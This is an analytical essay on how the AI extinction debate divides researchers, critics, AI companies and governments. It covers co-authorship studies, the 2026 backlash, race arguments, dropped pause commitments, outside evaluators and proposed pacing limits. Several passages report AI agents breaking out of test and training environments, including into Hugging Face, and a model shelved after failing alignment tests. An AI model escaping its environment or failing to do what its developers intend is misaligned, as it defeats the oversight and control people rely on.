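The dispute between people who warn of extinction and people who study present harms shows in who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety (the control of powerful systems) or AI ethics (matters such as bias and accountability). Only 9.5% of these papers contained keywords from both the safety and ethics lists.

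They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, and found that 83.1% stayed within one field. If authors who worked in only one of the two fields had paired up at random, about half of their collaborations would have been within a field. The links between the fields depend on few people and papers. Only 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

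The same data also suggest that the two fields overlap, since 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both. This measure can overstate mixing, because a single stray keyword is enough to count, but the keywords can also exaggerate the separation. For example, Roytburg and Miller place research on "interpretability" in safety and research on "transparency" in ethics, although they point out that both try to make opaque systems easier to understand.

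Researchers may also write separately without any ill will. A specialist in making models refuse dangerous requests has little reason to write a paper with someone who audits hiring software. Roytburg and Miller's statistical tests show that the separation is not random, but the tests would probably give the same result for two friendly specialisms. To find out whether this divide is unusual, researchers would need to compare it with divides between other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics.

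The essay *Views on AI aren't binary* argues that it is misleading to divide the debate into two camps. Much of the other evidence supports this. People who read about extinction in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not stop worrying about bias, and the 2023 pause letter drew on the founding texts of both fields. The two-camp picture could also discourage collaboration, because a young researcher who hears that the two fields are enemies may never approach a possible co-author in the other. The missing collaboration would then appear in the next network study as further evidence of a split.

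### The backlash of September 2026

None of these studies measures affective polarisation, which is dislike between opposing sides. The best-documented case of it is a few weeks of argument that began on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", whereas the one-sentence statement of 2023 had blamed nobody. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

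His posts had received 173 million views by late September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an article for the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that had attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism, the charitable movement that funds much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or attacked METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A calmer group argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack were circulating before September, and all spiked after Coxon resigned.

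The attacks also came from the top of the American government. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax.

Johnston concludes that people close to the AI industry generated or amplified much of the backlash. The accounts he found included those of two political groups with industry links, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and those of people at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that pays for some of this political work. He also found many posts by commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who regard the fears as hype.

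Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial interest took part in the backlash, but not how much of it they caused. He chose accounts that had joined in, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. A tie to a company is not proof of payment or instructions, and people who share an opinion often post at the same time in response to news. Johnston also has a side in the dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to account. He acknowledges that the organisations warning about AI are well funded, and says that powerful groups on both sides deserve suspicion.

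The count covers only hostility towards people who warn of extinction, and nobody has applied the same method to posts that attack AI developers, accelerationists or sceptics. The episode therefore shows that an extinction warning can provoke contempt for the people who give it, but not which side is more contemptuous or whether contempt is growing on either side.

### The critics' arguments

Some critics answered the warnings with arguments about AI. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) argues against Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario "AI 2027". Alexander has put the chance that AI will end humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker opens with the scenario's darker ending, in which an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before killing nearly everyone with biological weapons. He clearly expects readers to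 find it absurd.

The core of Pinker's case comes from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't bring with it a wish to dominate. Humans have that wish, he argued, because they evolved in competition with one another. He also argued that engineers test their products and improve them step by step. Several optimists in the study by Koçak and colleagues likewise held that a designed system would lack the drives that evolution produces. Pessimists reply that even an AI with no urge to dominate would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. Whether a very capable system would behave this way, and whether testing would catch it, are the kinds of causal questions on which Koçak and colleagues found the most disagreement.

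In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also wrote that false alarms about catastrophe can cause catastrophes. His examples were the "missile gap" and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified by the possibility of terrible weapons. Both alarms were about a human enemy, so they are better evidence against talk of an AI race than against warnings that AI itself could get out of control.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects more to who gets to state the probabilities than to the probabilities themselves. He thinks journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they build the technology, and asked too little about where their beliefs came from. In his view, the industry has spent years teaching the public to see its founders as geniuses whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, so insiders who warn about AI now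 flatter the industry as well as accuse it. This is a fair complaint about interviewers who had no follow-up questions. But even if everything Ball says about Silicon Valley's culture is right, we would still need to find out whether developers can control their systems.

Pinker and Alexander also disagree without contempt, though their opinions about extinction are about as far apart as any in Johnston's collection. This suggests that the size of a disagreement doesn't determine how hostile it becomes. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate for money, and Pinker declined because he thinks contests are a poor way to find the truth. But he calls Alexander a "blogger extraordinaire" and has written at length in reply.

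### The Antichrist in San Francisco

Opponents of extinction warnings can use apocalyptic language too. In September and October 2025 the investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the figure who in Christian tradition deceives and rules the world shortly before its end. Thiel argued, according to recordings obtained by newspapers, that such a ruler would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering safety from it. The modern catastrophes would include nuclear war, climate change and AI, and safety would require a world government that stops scientific progress. He gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

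Without the theology, part of Thiel's argument resembles Hobson and Corry's academic objection that emergency powers meant to save humanity could become permanent and global. But they criticise a way of thinking about security, while Thiel casts a living person as humanity's last enemy. A listener who took that literally could hardly accept a compromise on safety testing that Yudkowsky also supported. Thiel, who co-founded the defence software company Palantir, also has a financial stake in how governments regulate AI.

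Like the warnings they attack, the lectures describe an irreversible disaster that is close, that few people see, and that one group is bringing about. Nobody has measured their effect on listeners. But the lectures show that removing extinction warnings from the debate would not remove apocalyptic rhetoric, because people who fear regulation can also describe a final catastrophe.

### Threats and violence

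A few people have allegedly threatened or committed violence out of fear of AI. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a report that a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI might want to harm them. Stop AI said that he had assaulted one of its members and renounced non-violence. It had warned the police and AI companies, cut off his access to its money and repeated its commitment to peaceful protest. No attack on the offices followed.

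In a more serious case in April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside the company's headquarters soon afterwards. The federal complaint alleges that he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's coming extinction and encouraged the killing of AI executives. His public defender attributed his behaviour to a mental health crisis. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to AI development, condemned the attack and confirmed that he had used its public chat server.

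If prosecutors are right about the document, extinction warnings were at least the attacker's stated reason. He might still have harmed someone without them, since a person in crisis may attach his anger to whatever frightening idea is most prominent. Altman wrote after the attack that he had underestimated the power of words, but he was referring to a critical magazine article about him. AI can also provoke violence without any talk of extinction. In the same month as the attack, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note opposing data centres.

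Critics often point to Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, in which he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, and he has said that violence by individuals would be wrong and would not stop AI development. Organisations that warn of extinction have good reason to repeat his message about individual violence, because a desperate person could think their claim that every life is at stake justifies almost anything.

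A handful of incidents is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If two serious incidents occurred in a year, no others went unreported and the underlying danger was constant, the long-run average could plausibly be anything from one every four years to seven a year. If the Politico poll is accurate, more than 150 million American adults see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. To show that extinction warnings raise the danger, researchers would need to know how often people threaten executives in other controversial industries, and whether threats against AI companies rose after particular warnings by more than the companies' growing fame would explain.

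### What caused the division

Extinction warnings can't be the whole cause of the gap between liberals and conservatives. The most famous warnings appeared in the spring of 2023, and the two groups were equally afraid that year, so something later must have made them respond differently. One possibility is a change in party cues, the signals voters take from politicians they trust. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight, and The Washington Times links this change to the split over AI companies' reputations.

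The simplest version of that explanation doesn't fit YouGov's figures, however. If it were right, conservatives would have followed their president and become less afraid, but their level of fear stayed the same while liberals became more afraid. Liberals may have come to distrust AI because they saw its developers as allies of a president they opposed. They may also have read more of the warnings published in 2025 and 2026, or found them more convincing. The rhetoric would be responsible only in the last two cases, and a poll that records just ideology and fear can't distinguish them from the first.

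Older disputes explain more of the conflict among experts and campaigners. Arguments between safety and ethics researchers predate ChatGPT, and Johnston's nine lines of attack were already developing before Coxon gave critics a reason to use them. Insults like "woke" come from quarrels unrelated to AI. Money seems to have made the backlash louder and better organised, although it can't explain the critics with no industry ties. Coxon's warning did set off the episode, and by raising public attention to AI so suddenly, it also made the subject more valuable to politicians and lobbyists who wanted to take a side.

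An experiment could separate the effect of the warnings from that of party cues. Researchers could show one group Coxon's warning alone, a second the warning with Trump's dismissal of it, a third the warning with a leading Republican's support for it, and a fourth nothing. The rhetoric would be at fault if the warning alone pushed Democrats and Republicans apart, whereas party cues would be at fault if they moved apart only after reading a politician's view. Asking everyone how warmly they feel towards AI developers and safety campaigners would extend the test to affective polarisation.

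Repeated interviews with the same people would help explain what has already happened. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. The correlation between their two answers about AI's likely effect on the country was 0.64, so their opinions were far from fixed. A third round, with questions about which warnings and politicians' statements people had seen, could show who changed their minds after September and what they had heard before doing so. Interviews in countries where the same warnings circulated but the main parties had not taken sides would make a useful comparison.

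Records of payments would show the effect of money better than lists of connections, especially if paid accounts began posting attacks before unpaid ones did. The data needed to study the split among researchers already exist. Roytburg and Miller combined six years of papers into one network, but they could calculate the separation between safety and ethics researchers for each year. If the two groups were just as far apart in 2021 as in 2025, the extinction warnings of 2023 did not drive them apart.

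## The record of AI developers

The people who run the leading AI companies have helped spread extinction warnings and talk of an AI race while building the technology they warn about. They gave their reasons in emails, charters and essays, and their later decisions show how far the warnings restrained them.

### Two companies founded on distrust

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known AI laboratory, the previous year. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to the copy of the email in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

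Emails published by OpenAI show that in November 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a non-profit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. When the founders announced OpenAI that December, they wrote that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly, and that the world needed a leading laboratory that would put everyone's good above its own interest. They didn't mention beating Google, although Altman had argued in private for winning a race.

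Within two years, OpenAI's founders feared one another as well. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," referring to DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Sutskever shared that worry, but added that the company structure Musk wanted could let Musk become a dictator too. The email appears in The Tech Emails Files, a collection of evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

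In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge, because it believed safety advocacy alone would achieve too little.

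OpenAI was still citing this clause in 2023 as a safeguard against racing. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, writing instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise, although the charter stayed on OpenAI's website. The old promise would have been hard to enforce, because OpenAI would have judged both the rival's values and its chances of success. But it committed the company to conceding the race in some circumstances, which the newer wording does not.

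Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. This smaller change attracted more attention than it deserved, because the one-sentence mission in the 2018 charter didn't include the word either.

Dario Amodei, a former head of research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Amodei (2026) explains the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully people build AI, and rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He therefore thinks a careful company that also succeeded commercially could make the whole industry safer, and calls this a "Race to the Top".

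The mechanism Amodei describes works partly through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Amodei is an interested party writing more than five years after the event, whereas the OpenAI emails date from the time of the decisions.

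### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

Both companies began with a version of this argument. OpenAI's leaders said in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that they were building the technology partly for its benefits and partly because stopping it would be difficult and risky, since costs were falling and more groups were joining in. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

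The argument depends on whether someone else would build the technology about as soon, whether the newcomer is more careful and will stay so under pressure, and how the newcomer changes the race. An invented example shows how much the effect on the race matters. Three equal laboratories are competing, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A fourth, equally capable laboratory has only a 10% chance of causing one if it wins.

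| What happens | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| The fourth laboratory stays out | 20% |
| It joins and nobody else changes | 17.5% |
| It joins and everyone hurries, adding 2 points to each laboratory's risk | 19.5% |
| It joins and everyone hurries more, adding 3 points to each laboratory's risk | 20.5% |
| Everyone hurries by 3 points, but rivals copy its safety methods and cut their own risk by 3 | 18.25% |

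The newcomer has only a one-in-four chance of winning, so its extra care lowers the overall risk by 2.5 points, and a small increase in everyone's speed can cancel that. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on the last row. Anthropic can reduce the danger even in a race it loses if rivals copy its methods.

Every laboratory can use the argument at once, because each needs only to believe that it is more careful than the others. Suppose four laboratories enter the race one after another, and every entrant is equally likely to win. Each believes that its own AI would be 10 points less dangerous than anyone else's, and knows that its arrival will add 2 points to everyone's risk. The second expects to reduce the overall risk by 3 points, the third by 1.3 and the fourth by 0.5, so they all enter. If all four are equally careful, the risk is the same whoever wins, and the three later entrants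 have together added 6 points to it.

Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to build AI differently at Anthropic, Musk started xAI, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Some of these founders may have been right about the company they distrusted, but they can't all have been the most careful, and each new company added a competitor.

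The claim that a rival would build the same AI just as soon is weakest when that rival depends on the company considering a halt. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since the Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. A Chinese company could still overtake the American ones, but it would take longer than its current speed suggests.

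Yudkowsky, who thinks it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first, would reject the argument. Even where the argument holds, it only justifies refusing to stop alone. It gives a company no reason to oppose a limit that also binds its rivals, and a company that believes the argument should want such a limit.

### Amodei's entente

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei extended the same reasoning from companies to countries. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. Its members would secure their supply chains, develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from adversaries. They would use AI to achieve military superiority and share its benefits with countries that joined them. As the coalition grew, its opponents would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep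 competing.

Amodei combines extinction warnings with talk of an AI race. He thinks AI could escape human control, and that an authoritarian government could use it to dominate everyone else. He wants democracies to lead in AI, both to keep the technology from dictators and to give its builders time to be careful. In a 2025 essay on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, he wrote that even a temporary lead might become "a durable advantage", because AI can help make better AI. Aschenbrenner's plan is similar, though Amodei puts more weight on sharing the benefits.

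Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that a race to AGI would end with AI in control rather than with a democratic victory, because researchers were much closer to building such systems than to controlling them. The dispute is over whether the control problem can be solved while the coalition still holds its lead, as Amodei's strategy requires.

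Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, objects that race talk could make an invasion of Taiwan more likely, as well as speed up Chinese research. If Chinese leaders believe that falling behind means permanent subjection, they might try to halt everyone's progress by disrupting the production of advanced chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. As an alternative, Werner suggests letting rivals use the best American models on secure hardware, so that they have less reason to fear exclusion.

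Werner's objection has more force because Werner shares the main premise, that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage. Werner also concedes that warning about China may be the only reliable way to win bipartisan support in the US for public investment. An AI company could therefore talk of an AI race for sensible domestic reasons and still alarm a foreign government.

Others doubt that a technical lead would give the coalition the power Amodei expects. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 despite its overwhelming technological superiority over the Taliban, because most wars are limited and political will matters. This is a good objection to assuming that better AI always brings victory, but it is weaker against superintelligence, which might be able to do things that no earlier military advantage allowed.

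By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about speed but kept the same order of steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, then democracies would agree limits among themselves, and then they would seek an agreement with China while keeping their export controls on chips. He wrote that the steps need not come strictly in that order. Chinese critics nevertheless called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The Soviet Union had the same suspicion of the Baruch Plan, and Amodei invites that suspicion again by promising that the United States can slow down without losing its lead.

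### Restraint, promised and practised

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause training. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

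This was the "someone less careful" argument again, this time used to release Anthropic from a promise meant to show that it was careful. The reasoning has some basis, since stopping alone in an assurance game is a mistake if the rivals are certain to race. But Anthropic's rivals were already racing when it made the promise in 2023, so the change makes its other voluntary promises less reassuring. In one of these, from Amodei's November essay, Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and only Anthropic can decide whether that condition has been met.

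In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought this might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's rules, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm that. It deactivated the research model involved, which it had never planned to release.

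OpenAI says that in September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training environment. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

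This is better evidence of restraint than any signature, since OpenAI delayed a product while its competitors were selling theirs. But the evidence is limited, because a company also has commercial reasons to hold back a model that deceives its users, and customers waited only weeks for a replacement. The case shows that OpenAI will delay a model that fails its tests, but not what it would do if the next model failed too and a rival was about to overtake it.

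Both companies also allow outside assessment. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a testing organisation, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can remove some confidential details. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists figures that such evaluators could check, including how much AI research AI systems do and how the company divides its computing power.

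METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the first results of this access, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it might have helped other developers move faster.

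Arms inspectors face the same trade-off between openness and secrecy. If the redactions were made honestly, publishing everything might have sped up the AI race, but readers have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports its conclusions. An inspector who reported to a regulator could at least show the regulator the full evidence without revealing it to rivals.

OpenAI's announcement on evaluators came about a month after Anthropic's, so it may also be an example of the race to the top. But by then the White House was recommending similar steps to the whole industry, so OpenAI might have done the same without Anthropic.

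### Towards joint limits

In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. Anthropic had made a similar call the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of rival companies then asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior researchers from Google and Meta. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gave a later total of 1,324 signers.

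The signers were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause, only the option of one. Their statement therefore shows little about what they would accept, as with the 2023 extinction statement. Still, tools for verifying a slowdown could provide the trust that an assurance game requires. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, which was also the Center for AI Safety's aim in 2023.

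Support for the statement varied between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are based on rough staff totals from LinkedIn. Half of the 1,095 signers in that count worked at Anthropic, and Musk's xAI did not appear in it. Most employees did not sign, but that could mean they disagreed, were cautious or had never seen the statement.

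The chief executives followed. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that by 9 September OpenAI was pleading for a slower race. A few days later Amodei published his plan. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in showed how a group of AI agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

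Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He also points out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even if they trust one another.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that all leading developers accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would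 happen to a company that broke it.

The proposal also contains some of the language of competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman praise commercial competition and describe countries' growing stake in having the most capable systems. In a short commentary on the proposal, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism fits the text, which sets no numerical limit that anyone could break. But it may be unfair to the proposal's purpose, since a company that set a number for everyone on its own would have been even less likely to win agreement.

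Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on progress would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

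Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures, but he objected to relying on loss. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay above the floor and keep making its models more capable in the second stage. Kaplan argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

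Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how each model divides it into tokens, so companies would need a shared test to compare results. Engineers can work on these problems. More important for cooperation, two fierce competitors were arguing in public about how to measure a common limit and had both released data they would normally keep secret, although neither had yet agreed to be bound by such a limit.

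### Dissent among people who share the fear

By 2024 some employees had decided that their companies could not police themselves. That year, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation when they warned about serious risks. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking about such risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

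The dissent became much more public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave the warning that later drew an organised backlash. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent signers of the 2023 extinction statement, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

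Bengio's advice relies on the "someone less careful" argument, applied to a single job. An engineer who leaves may make room for somebody who cares less about safety, which is a reason to stay. But if Amodei is right that companies improve their practices to attract careful recruits, careful people could exert the same pressure by refusing to work for any of them. That would work best if many refused at once and said why, since one researcher who left quietly would probably change very little.

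On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitments in February. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. Amodei had signed the same organisation's extinction statement in 2023.

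Shared fear has therefore united employees of rival companies behind a request for tools that would bind all of them, but it has also divided people who build AI carefully, as they see it, from people who think no company should be building it at this speed. The two groups largely agree about the danger but disagree about whether taking part in AI development reduces it. The November statement targeted the company whose staff were most likely to sign the July petition, which suggests that agreeing about a catastrophe doesn't by itself create trust.

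Some people who don't share the fear also signed the November statement. The signers included some accelerationists, as well as Tegmark and Steven Pinker, who disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still object to a company that warns of disaster and carries on, since either the warning is exaggerated or the conduct is reckless. The signers can therefore share this criticism of Anthropic and still disagree about what it should do next.

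### The charge that doom sells

Many critics argue that companies warn about their own products because the warnings make the products seem powerful. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims but presents them as dangers instead of benefits. For example, someone who says that AI will end the world accepts the seller's claim that it is immensely powerful.

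Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings about AI can work as advertising, "intentional or not", even when the risks are real. AI companies need enormous sums before they have proved that they can earn them back, so they need investors to believe the technology is extraordinary. Warning that AI could wipe out civilisation also implies that it can handle routine work such as answering emails. Serazio notes that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after the pause letter of 2023, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

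Investors may favour founders who are convinced that AI will change everything, and many of those founders will also be sincerely afraid of it. The industry would then end up with leaders who talk about catastrophe even though none of them meant it as a sales tactic.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the related suspicion that a company in the lead could gain from a slowdown if the rules made it harder to catch. When Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares, and had told investors that it saw a market of $30 trillion. But Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal, even though the rules would have kept their companies behind. They may have shared his fear, or they may have expected the rules never to take effect.

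Marketing does not explain the warnings in general. Bengio has no AI model to sell, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Coxon and Robinson gave up jobs at two of the most valuable companies in the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take them back.

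Serazio's own research also suggests a limit to the charge. He studied more than 70 television advertisements for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and personal empowerment, so companies evidently don't use the threat of extinction to advertise to ordinary customers. Warnings of doom may still impress investors, who want to know how large the market could become. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies warn more often before they raise money, and whether their valuations rise after a warning, after accounting for other news.

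### Reading motives from words and conduct

The 2015 emails are only moderate evidence of how much Altman himself feared Google. He wrote them in private, before he had a product, which suggests he was sincere, but he was also pitching to Musk, a potential donor already well known for fearing AI. The emails do show that fear of Google was a good argument to use on Musk.

A developer's actions are stronger evidence of its beliefs when they go against its interests. An executive risks little by signing a statement. Publishing loss figures gives competitors some information, admitting evaluators risks embarrassment, and pausing a training run takes time and money. Each of these actions also has a selfish explanation. Evaluators can reassure customers, and a pause after a security failure may prevent lawsuits. A resignation is harder to explain by self-interest, though it can bring fame, and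 it is evidence about the person who leaves rather than the company.

Sincere motives don't guarantee a safe result. Everyone who founded a laboratory to keep AI out of worse hands may have been sincere, and they would still have produced a race among many competitors. A proposal made with bad motives can still be useful, because an enforceable limit would bind a cynical company as firmly as an honest one.

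A leading company's conduct would be most informative if it halted for a long time while its rivals carried on, as Anthropic once promised to do. The nearest example is OpenAI's suspension of training in September. OpenAI says the suspension came "at a real competitive cost", but only an outsider with access to its records could work out how large that cost was.

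## The record of governments: talk of a race with China

AI companies often justify continuing to build AI by pointing to less careful rivals, and American officials make a similar argument about China. Since 2017, politicians, military contractors and technology companies have used the need to beat China to ask for research money, weapons contracts, a ban on selling chips, permission to sell them, and fewer safety rules. Speeches, regulations and lobbying papers show who made the argument and what they wanted. It is much harder to tell whether American policy would have been different without it.

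### From a Chinese plan to an American commission

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, and DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. The plan's goal of making China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 caught American attention. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The plan therefore added to a commercial boom that was already under way.

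Some of the first Americans to warn of a race with China stood to gain from doing so. Transformer, which traced the argument from 2017 to 2026, cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

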